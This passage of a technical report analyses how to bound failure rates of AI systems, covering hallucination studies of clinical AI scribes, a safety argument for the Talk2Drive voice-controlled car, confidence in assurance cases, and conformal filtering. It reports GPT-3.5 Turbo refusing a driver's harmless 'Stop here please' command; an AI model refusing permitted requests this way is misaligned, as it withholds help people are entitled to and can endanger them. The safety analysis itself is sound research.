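| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Levels 4 and 5 are unacceptable. Level 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, level 2 is tolerable if the cost of further reduction would outweigh the benefit, and level 1 needs no action. The severity ratings are fairly concrete: "major" includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" includes the deaths of several. The likelihoods are defined only in words. "Low" means that the hazard could occur "but in the great majority of occasions will not", and "very low" means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. If a fabricated dose could kill one patient, the risk is undesirable or tolerable depending on which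 of those two likelihoods is chosen.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, defined the likelihood categories with percentages instead of phrases. An error is "very low" in likelihood if it occurs in under 1% of cases, "low" up to 10% and "medium" up to 60%. These bands are cautious in one respect, because they apply to errors in the notes, most of which would never harm anyone. But the team tested each version of their system on only 25 notes. By the zero-failure rule, 25 notes without an error give an upper limit of 11% at 95% confidence, which does not rule out "medium". Justifying "very low" would take 299 notes without an error. Even then, the rate could be just under 1%, or almost 10,000 faulty notes in a million, which few people would call negligible.

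### What Asgari and colleagues counted

The same study provides the most detailed published count of a scribe's errors. The researchers gave GPT-4 transcripts of mock primary care consultations and had it write notes under various instructions. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

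The doctors found 191 sentences, or 1.47%, that the transcript did not support. The paper calls all of these hallucinations, but they include more than fabrication:

| Type | Sentences | Share of the 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: nobody said it | 82 | 43% |
| Negation: the note denies a relevant fact | 56 | 29% |
| Context: the note mixes up separate topics | 33 | 17% |
| Causality: the note invents a cause | 20 | 10% |

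In one note, the model invented an urgent referral to an emergency department. In another, it wrote that there were no other significant symptoms, although the patient had reported feeling tired and hot. Counting only the first row, 0.63% of sentences contained fabrications.

Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the 191 unsupported sentences (44%) and 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%) as major errors. They report an omission rate of 3.45%, but the denominator is the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, many of which no clinician would write down. The notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.42 unsupported sentences each. An unsupported sentence was more likely to be major than an omission was, but omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported sentences. A safety case that limited only fabrication would therefore leave out most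 of the major errors in this study.

The paper doesn't report how often the two doctors disagreed, which a reader would need to estimate how many errors both of them missed. If each doctor flagged 150 of the 191 sentences and they agreed on 109, then each caught about 73% of what the other found. Assuming they miss errors independently, the true total would be about 150 × 150 / 109, or 206. If instead each flagged 120 and they agreed on only 49, the estimate would rise to 294, and the error rate would rise from 1.47% to 2.3%. Both estimates would be too low if the doctors tended to miss the same subtle errors.

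All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an ambient scribe. They disclose this but declare no competing interests. Two of them, including the chief executive, reviewed all the annotations and scored their effect on safety, so the supplier's staff made the final decision on what counted as an error. The count may still be right, but a regulator would want someone outside the company to repeat it.

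### From a sentence rate to a note rate

If the 12,999 sentences were independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the error rate would run from 1.27% to 1.69%. However, nearly all of them came from the same 25 consultations, which the model summarised repeatedly under different instructions. A confusing consultation can cause errors in many of the notes written from it. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

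1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sentences per consultation, here about 520, and ρ is the correlation between errors in sentences from the same consultation. Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 6.2 and the width of the interval by 2.5, so that it runs from about 0.95% to 2.0%. For a claim about consultations in general, the sample is closer to 25 than to 13,000.

Pooling the experiments creates a different problem, because they did not all test the same thing. In one, clinicians wrote the notes for comparison. Another tested how well a second pass by the model could repair a deliberately bad note. The number of unsupported statements also varied widely with the model's instructions. When the model first had to list the facts in the transcript, its 25 notes contained 54 unsupported statements, more than a quarter of the study's total. With the best instructions, 25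 notes contained three. The pooled rate of 1.47% therefore may not match the error rate of the one configuration a hospital buys.

The best configuration has too little data for a useful bound. If its three errors were in three different notes, the error rate per note was 12%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 31%. It made no major omissions, which taken alone supports an upper limit of 11% on their rate. But the researchers used the same consultations to improve the instructions and to score them. Allowing for a choice among 18 configurations, as a generalisation bound allows for the choice of a network, raises the limit to 21%. Small counts also make some of the improvements uncertain. Major hallucinations fell from four to one after one change of instructions, but if the two sets of instructions were equally good, a split at least that favourable would occur 19% of the time.

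Clinicians and patients use whole notes, so the rate per note matters more than the rate per sentence. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences. At the pooled rate, and with independent errors, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one unsupported sentence is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 36%

If errors are independent, about 18% of notes would contain at least one major error. If errors cluster, fewer notes are faulty, but each contains more errors. With three errors in every faulty note, only 14% of the 450 notes would have been faulty. To reduce the share of faulty notes to one in 1,000 with independent errors, the developers would have to cut the error rate per sentence by a factor of about 440.

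### Later studies

Published rates vary enormously. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, cite a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation with hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risks to patients. Much of the variation comes from what each team counts and who does the counting, as three studies of scribes illustrate:

| Study | Notes by AI | Who judged them | What they counted | Share of notes affected |
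|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, including the comparison set | Two doctors with the transcript | Any unsupported sentence | About 36%, by calculation |
| Palm and colleagues | 97 | Two specialists with the recording | Any hallucination | 31% |
| Taylor | 356 | The physician who saw the patient | Inaccurate content that the AI made up | 11.5% |

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used recordings of real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, an AI scribe generated one note, and a specialist who had not met the patient wrote another from the same recording. Reviewers who did not know which was which found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the specialists', yet preferred the scribe's notes overall, by 47% to 39%. The study covered 97 visits, so the 95% interval for the 31%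 figure is about 22% to 41%.

The researchers report a p-value of 0.01 for the difference between the scribe and the specialists. A simple calculation gives that value if it treats all 388 reviews as independent, but two reviews of the same note are not independent. Counting each note once gives about 0.08, although an analysis that paired the notes by visit might give a lower value. The visits were also not a random sample of practice. The team screened 930 and kept 126, excluding those with very poor audio, those not in English and those in which someone could identify the patient. A scribe might make more errors when the audio is poor. Several authors worked for Suki AI, which makes the scribe.

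A pilot at the University of California, Davis, tested an AI scribe in conditions closer to ordinary use. In Taylor (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated notes, omissions in 18%, and at least one error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3%. The serious errors included a note that wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes and one that added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

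The 5.3% comes from 19 of 356 notes, which gives an upper limit of just under 8% at 95% confidence. This is a usable bound on a defined failure if its assumptions hold. The physicians were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the sample may not represent the clinic. They also judged the notes without systematically checking them against a transcript, so they could not notice that a remark was missing if they had forgotten it. But they could recognise a true statement that nobody had said aloud, which Asgari's reviewers would have counted as an error.

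The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standardised visits. According to the trade magazine RT, 30 raters who did not know who or what had written each note scored the clinicians' notes higher in all ten areas of quality, including accuracy. The evaluation did not produce an error rate. Quality scores cannot be converted into a probability of fabrication, and five visits would be too few to bound that probability anyway.

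Great Ormond Street Hospital's innovation unit led a trial of the Tortus scribe in settings from general practice to the London Ambulance Service. GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the team switched off software updates to keep the product the same throughout, which is necessary for bounding its error rate. But the team mainly measured clinicians' time and workload, and what patients and staff thought of the scribe.

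The counts above also come from old versions of the software. Asgari and colleagues used a GPT-4 model from 2023, Palm's notes date from October 2024, and Taylor's date from summer 2024. Today's scribes probably make fewer errors.

### Comparison with human notes

Clinicians also write things that nobody said, so a hospital might claim only that an AI scribe is no worse than clinicians. This is easier to show than an absolute limit on its error rate. If the same reviewers judge both sets of notes and miss half the errors in each, both measured rates are too low, but their ratio is still correct.

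The evidence conflicts on whether AI-written notes are better than clinicians' notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. Their best configuration averaged 0.12 unsupported statements and 2.2 omissions per note, and they describe their results as better than human. Notes that clinicians wrote from the mock transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Palm and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in specialists' notes than in AI-written ones, and the Veterans Health Administration's raters preferred the clinicians' notes in every area.

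None of these comparisons matches the choice a hospital faces. The human authors worked from recordings or transcripts of patients they had never met, whereas clinicians normally write about conversations they took part in. The AI scribes' notes were unedited drafts, which clinicians are supposed to correct before filing. A fairer trial would compare notes clinicians write themselves with AI drafts they have corrected.

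### How much clinician review can add

The official position depends on that correction. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to hospital leaders, makes users responsible for checking and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it. In effect the clinician is a guard, a separate check that stops bad outputs from getting through. The share of wrong outputs that a guard lets through is its false acceptance rate. For a serious error to reach the record, the scribe has to make it and the clinician has to miss it, so

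errors in final notes = errors in drafts × false acceptance rate

With serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, a clinician who misses half of them leaves about 27 faulty notes in every 1,000, and one who misses a tenth leaves about five. To reduce that to one in 1,000, clinicians would have to catch more than 98% of serious errors.

Neither Asgari nor Taylor measured how many errors clinicians catch in normal use, but Taylor does report how much they edited. Of 960 notes with data, 15% went into the record unchanged, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. The average for individual physicians ranged from 2% to 69%. These figures don't establish how carefully physicians reviewed the notes. Physicians gave 68% of the rated notes a perfect score, so they could have read carefully and still left 15% untouched. A physician can also rewrite half a note for style and still overlook a wrong dose.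 The study would have had to link the edits to known errors to tell these cases apart.

A hospital could feasibly measure the false acceptance rate by planting errors in drafts and counting how many survive review. If clinicians caught all of 200 planted serious errors, the upper limit on the rate would be 1.5% at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the 8% limit from the Davis pilot gives a bound of about 1.2 serious errors per 1,000 final notes, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. That is close to the weak level on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale.

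The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and that clinicians read as carefully in routine work as they do in a trial. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes the second assumption doubtful. NHS England lists it among the risks that hospitals must manage, and Taylor recommends watching for a rise in unedited notes as a sign that clinicians are checking less carefully.

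Automation bias also means that the two factors in the formula may not be independent, because clinicians who rarely find mistakes have less reason to look for them. If a new model halves the number of serious errors in drafts, but clinicians then miss 20% of them instead of 10%, the final notes will contain as many serious errors as before. A hospital would therefore need to repeat both measurements after a major update. NHS England advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance whenever the supplier changes the model.

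## A safety case for a language model that steers a car

A clinician can correct an AI scribe's note before anyone relies on it, but a driver has much less time to correct a car. Talk2Drive, an open-source research system from Purdue University, lets people control a car by voice. Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribes the driver's command. A language model reads the transcript and instructions for the current setting, then chooses a script, a short program that might change lanes, adjust the speed or stop the car. The vehicle's computer runs the script.

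In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety argument for this kind of system and tested Talk2Drive to gather evidence for it. They found that existing methods cannot complete the argument. Three of the four authors work at the University of York and the fourth at Jaguar Land Rover.

### The argument, goal by goal

The argument uses Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out an assurance case as a tree. Each goal is a claim supported by smaller goals or by evidence. Notes beside the goals define terms and give justifications, which here come mainly from two international standards for road vehicles.

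ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. A correct response that comes too late is one example, so Feakins and colleagues treat latency under this standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles, including value alignment, which means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and intentions. It devotes only a few short sections to value alignment and suggests adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and reward modelling, in which developers train a model on ratings of its answers.

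The top goal covers the whole voice-control feature in a particular vehicle and use. The argument then divides into hazardous events. Feakins and colleagues develop one of these, delayed steering, and give two possible causes for it.

| Goal | What it covers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The feature is safe in its vehicle and setting | Depends on all the goals below |
| G1 | Control of the risk of delayed steering | Depends on G2 and G3 |
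| G2 | Delay due to value misalignment | Depends on the next three rows |
| G2.1, G2.4, G2.5 | Choosing a suitable model, for this use and in general | Largely untested |
| G2.2, G2.6 | Evaluating the model and fine-tuning it | Incomplete: every model tested made errors |
| G2.3, G2.7 | Guardrails, including a safety monitor | Incomplete: unclear how a monitor would work |
| G3 | Delay due to latency, controlled through computing power, choice of model, and continuous testing | Incomplete: most models are too slow |

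Both branches therefore end in goals without enough support. None of the goals, as Feakins and colleagues describe them, includes a failure rate, so even a complete argument would not give a regulator a bound. A turn made on time but in the wrong direction would also need its own branch, because G1 is about delay. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that anyone putting a language model in control of a car would have to address many other hazards, including hallucination and malicious instructions hidden in the input.

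They hope that other teams will reuse the argument for other failures. More general templates for AI safety cases also exist. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish arguments that a system is unable to cause a harm, that controls would prevent it, and that the system can be trusted not to cause it. The inability argument does not apply here, because a model that can steer a car can also crash it. Choosing and evaluating the model support the trust argument, and guardrails support the control argument. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers templates for a more ambitious design, the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into driving actions.

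### Thirty spoken commands

To test the argument, Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 fixed commands to Talk2Drive, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They repeated the commands with four language models, then compared the script each model selected with the one selected by Talk2Drive's own keyword rules.

| Model | Agreement with keyword rules | Average time from speech to command | Longest time |
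|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | over 17.5 seconds | 105 seconds |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 86 metres during GPT-5.2's average response time and almost three kilometres during Gemini's longest. Gemini was slow because it reasons at length before answering, and Feakins and colleagues consider such models entirely unsuitable for this job. They stopped testing a larger Gemini model because it took too long. A faster language model would solve only part of the problem, because Whisper's transcription took an average of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds of the total response time, and the car travels at least 33 metres while it runs.

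GPT-3.5 Turbo made the most striking error. When the driver said "Stop here please", the model replied that it could not assist with that request. Such a refusal can itself be dangerous in a moving car. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this training can make them decline harmless ones too.

Other errors began with the transcript. In Claude's run, Whisper produced no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude chose a lane change to the left. In GPT-5.2's run, Whisper transcribed a request to leave easily after an event as a sentence in Welsh. In Gemini's, it transcribed an instruction to wait for an oncoming vehicle as the single word "you". GPT-5.2 and Gemini still chose the same script as the keyword rules, which counted as agreement, although "you" gave Gemini no information about what the driver wanted. A safer system might have asked the driver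 to repeat the command.

Feakins and colleagues stress that the agreement figures are not success rates. For "Please speed up", the keyword rules chose a lane change to the left and all four models did the same. These count as four agreements, even though all four would be failures for a driver who wanted only to accelerate. When the driver said that the vehicle in front was weird, the rules chose a lane change but GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed, which might have been safer. To measure an error rate, a team would first need a better oracle, probably people who know what the driver meant and can see the road.

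The comparison between models is also weak. Feakins and colleagues spoke the commands again for each model, so the transcripts differed, and Whisper's average word error rate ranged from 9% to 17%. With only 30 commands, the 95% interval for agreement is 51% to 85% for GPT-5.2 and 37% to 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Feakins and colleagues offer the experiment as evidence that these failures happen, not as a measure of how often. One refusal is enough to disprove a claim that the model always obeys an order to stop. But by the zero-failure rule, 30 commands without an error would show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, at 95% confidence, and only if the commands were a random sample of what drivers say. With one failure in 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

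A much larger test would be feasible. At four commands a minute, the 2,995 error-free commands needed for a bound of one in 1,000 would take about 12.5 hours. The hard part would be collecting commands that represent real use, with road noise, regional accents and passengers talking, and judging the responses correctly.

### What the car maker cannot see

Car makers can normally require the supplier of a machine-learning component to follow good practice at every stage, from collecting the data to testing the finished model, and keep the records as evidence. With a general-purpose language model, the developer has already chosen the data and training for a huge range of uses. The car maker has no control over those choices and minimal access to the technical details. Feakins and colleagues describe this as a split between "upstream" assurance of the model and "downstream" assurance of the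 vehicle that uses it.

The split limits which ISO/PAS 8800 methods a car maker can use. It can test the model and apply an ethical framework to the vehicle. It can specify values by writing instructions for the model, but then it has to rely on the model to follow them. Reward modelling is expensive, and usually only the developer does it. Fine-tuning the model on driving commands might reduce errors, but Feakins and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects. A car maker that fine-tunes the model therefore has to repeat the model's general safety tests as well as the driving tests.

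Testing a model doesn't require access to its training process, but the results apply only to the version tested. If the car sends each transcript to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change or withdraw that model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since the experiment, and its results may not apply to them. The car maker could ask for a contract that fixes the version, or install a model with openly available weights in the car. Either would keep the test results valid for longer, but the car maker still wouldn't know how the developer trained the model. It would also have to repeat the tests before adopting any later improvements.

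### How confident can anyone be in an argument?

A safety argument can give reasons to believe that a failure rate measured in tests also applies on the road. The reasons are that the test commands resemble real ones, that the judges recognise errors, and that the car runs the tested version. The argument cannot lower the measured rate, and how much it adds depends on how confident people can be in those reasons.

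In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a method for building and judging such arguments. The developers first build a case in which each claim follows logically from the claims and evidence below it. They and outside critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The developers resolve each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Only a case that passes the logical check gets a numerical confidence.

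Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds of defeater, and Talk2Drive provides examples of each. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, as the refusal contradicts the claim that the model obeys every order to stop. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the unreliability of judging by keyword rules. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound. For example, good results with a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone may not carry over to a noisy car. Every claim above a defeater counts as unsupported until somebody resolves it, so nobody using this method would yet calculate a confidence for Talk2Drive's top goal.

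Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the critics come from outside the company, because developers want their own case to succeed and may overlook its weaknesses. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers did not start out expecting the system to be safe.

To see whether the method could produce a useful number, Barrett and colleagues applied it to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This required the company to detect the attack within a day, revise its safety case within five days, and shut the model down within one more. With four supporting assumptions, the claim had seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, confidence in the claim is their product:

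P(claim) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>7</sub>

A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts, because the chance that at least one part is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) + … + (1 − p<sub>7</sub>)]

Multiplying the illustrative confidences, which were mostly between 60% and 90%, gave about 20% overall, and the cautious method gave zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each part would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, especially for parts that depend on predicting how people will behave. A complete safety case has many more parts, which makes it harder still. They nevertheless recommend assessing confidence, because looking for doubts improves the case even if the final number is unreliable.

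The separate confidences usually come from expert judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues tried this with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which they told to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than forecasts from the Metaculus website. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and the eighth 19%.

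When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. The method is therefore reproducible, but this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The forecasting questions also had known outcomes to check against, whereas nobody has a comparable record for defeaters in AI safety cases.

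### Better formulas, and an objection to all of them

Bloomfield and Rushby had suggested the two formulas that Barrett and colleagues used. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these formulas for general use, because the calculated confidence falls as an argument grows, almost regardless of its content. In their new method, the formula depends on how the claims relate. If two different kinds of evidence support the same claim, the claim is in doubt only where both fail, so the method multiplies the two doubts together. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis leave a doubt of 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. If there is only 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent, the result falls to about 90%.

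That last condition would be difficult to meet in Talk2Drive. A car maker might combine tests of the language model with a keyword check on its commands, but both rely on Whisper's transcript, so both could approve the wrong manoeuvre if Whisper misheard the driver. The new method also leaves confidence in the cyberattack example at about 22%, before allowing for any doubt about how the steps fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the confidence in the example's three steps is correct here, because each step depends on the one before.

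A more basic objection is that nobody has shown such numbers are trustworthy. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). The inventors had usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past systems. For nine of the 12, Graydon and Holloway found examples that gave implausible answers.

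One of these examples was an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Confidence that the list is complete should matter a great deal, but when Graydon and Holloway lowered that confidence from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another example, a technique averaged the confidences in two claims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

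Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using their method would reject the first argument before calculating anything, because its list is almost certainly incomplete. They consider the second example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. These are reasonable answers to the particular examples, but Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies showing that the numbers predict which systems turn out to be safe, and the replies don't provide any. Practitioners seem to share the doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively.

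### From doubt to a chance of failure

Even if an expert can honestly state a confidence in a bound despite these objections, someone still has to decide what to do with the remaining doubt. This problem came up at Sizewell B, where the software's original target was one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported that target strongly enough, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that some people reasoned at the time that they were fairly confident in the stricter figure, so they could safely treat the weaker one as true. The paper works out when that step is valid.

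Let y be the bound and x the doubt about it. The expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic view consistent with this belief is that the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and 1 if the expert is wrong, so that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

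(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 95% confidence in a bound of one in 1,000, the doubt x is 0.05 and the bound y is 0.001. The guaranteed limit is therefore 0.05095, or about 5%, with the doubt contributing fifty times as much as the bound.

| Bound claimed | Confidence in it | Guaranteed limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5.1% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 5.0% |
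| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% | 0.1% |

A stricter bound hardly helps unless confidence in it rises too. To guarantee a limit of one in 1,000, an expert could claim one in 10,000 with 99.91% confidence. If that claim depended on a seven-part argument like the one Barrett and colleagues examined, each part would need about 99.987% confidence.

The rule can also be used to calculate how much a change of model weakens the guarantee. Suppose a car maker is 99% confident that its voice control fails at most once in 1,000 commands. The supplier then updates the model, and the car maker is 90% confident that the new version performs no worse. If the two judgements are independent, the car maker's confidence that the new version meets the same bound falls to 89%, and the guaranteed limit on the probability of failure per command rises from about 1% to 11%.

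Certain failure is an extreme assumption, and successful tests soon rule it out. After n demands without a failure, the pessimist has to suppose some lower failure probability z that could have escaped notice, and chooses the z that gives the worst result in

[y(1 − y)<sup>n</sup>(1 − x) + z(1 − z)<sup>n</sup>x] / [(1 − y)<sup>n</sup>(1 − x) + (1 − z)<sup>n</sup>x]

Bishop and colleagues calculated the result for a bound of one in 2,000, or 0.05%:

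| Demands without a failure | 90% initial confidence | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 30 | 0.18% | 0.11% | 0.062% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

At best, an argument can lower the failure rate that a test supports. After 30 commands without a failure, an observer who treats every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure at one in 32, or about 3%. An expert who began with justified 95% confidence that the rate was no more than one in 2,000 could put it at no more than 0.11%. A longer test can't bring that limit below one in 2,000 unless the expert is willing to say more, for instance that the system might be perfect. Language models are known to fail sometimes, and Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it harder to defend a tiny failure rate for such a system than a chance of perfection in a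 very simple one.

The 95% also has to come from evidence other than the 30 commands, and a car maker has little evidence from the model's development. Clean tests reduce only doubts about how the system performs in the tests. Another thousand clean results obtained in the same way would not reduce the doubt that the commands are unrepresentative or that the judges miss errors. A 5% doubt of that kind keeps the guaranteed limit at about 5%.

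An expert may be able to rule out, on other grounds, that the system fails on every command. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace that worst case with a less extreme one. If the car maker were sure that its system fails on at most one command in ten, then 95% confidence in one in 1,000 would give a limit of 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%, with 0.5 percentage points still coming from the 5% doubt.

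Real use can slowly reduce doubts that laboratory tests cannot, because real drivers supply the true operational profile. In one of the paper's examples, assessors start with 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100,000 missions, and need about 1,000 missions without an accident before they can rely on a limit of one in 10,000. If a car maker relied on such a record for its voice control and the supplier then released a new model, all those missions might no longer be relevant.

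## Conformal filtering and its guarantee on an answer's claims

Conformal filtering can reduce the share of a language model's answers that contain a false claim to a chosen target, because it deletes the claims most likely to be false. The safety argument for Talk2Drive, by contrast, could not lower the failure rate that its tests measured. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal filtering by adapting conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s. Conformal prediction attaches a statistical guarantee to the output of any predictive model without examining how the model works. This makes it attractive for language models, which are far too large for the verifiers that handled the ACAS Xu networks.

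### How the filter works

The user first chooses an error target α, the largest acceptable share of answers with a false claim in them. The developer then collects n questions of the kind the system will face, has the model answer them, and calibrates the filter on the answers:

1. Split each answer into separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 do this.
2. Score each claim for how likely it is to be true. Their most effective score came from having GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contained the claim.
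3. Label each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If the filter keeps claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
5. Sort the n thresholds and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

In every new answer, the filter deletes the claims that do not score above this threshold and joins the rest into a text.

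Suppose a calibration answer has four claims, with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the one that scored 3 is false. The answer's threshold is then 3, so the filter keeps the first two claims and deletes the false one, but it also deletes the true claim that scored 1. An answer without false claims needs no deletions, so its threshold is below all its scores.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 GPT-4 answers in each of three areas. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. For short biographies, the filter removed about half the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, it removed a tenth of the claims and raised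 the share by a similar amount. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his date of birth and three award nominations but kept the outline of his career.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration answers and the new answer could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. The new answer has a lowest safe threshold too, although nobody knows it because nobody has labelled the claims. If someone could sort all n + 1 thresholds, the new one would be equally likely to land in any position. It therefore lands among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). When it does, the filter's threshold is at least as high as the new answer requires, and the filter deletes every false claim. So

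P(no false claim survives) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the filter uses the 90th smallest threshold. The new answer's threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the calibration thresholds, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the filter's threshold, which gives the 90% guarantee.

The proof requires no assumptions about the language model or the quality of the scores. The filter would meet its target even with random scores, but it would delete far more true claims.

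### How many examples a target needs

If α is below 1/(n + 1), the formula gives k = n + 1, but there are only n thresholds, so the filter can meet the target only by deleting everything. A target of one faulty answer in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 labelled answers. With exactly 999, the filter has to use the highest threshold, so a single falsehood with a high score can determine how much the filter deletes from every later answer.

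The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 clean tests for a bound of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so 999 looks like a bargain. But the conformal guarantee comes with no confidence level. It holds on average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, shows how much this matters when the examples are independent. In the simplest case, where no two thresholds tie, the true share of answers without a false claim follows a known distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k). For a filter that uses the highest of n thresholds, the chance that the true error rate exceeds p is then

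(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

This is the same expression as in the zero-failure rule. With 999 examples, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above one in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 examples, as in ordinary testing.

In the example with 99 answers, the true error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/101), or about three percentage points. It has a 46% chance of exceeding the 10% target and a 6% chance of exceeding 15%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls the second kind of result a bad calibration event and notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean. Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation when they repeatedly calibrated on half of their 50 answers and tested on the other half. The share of answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

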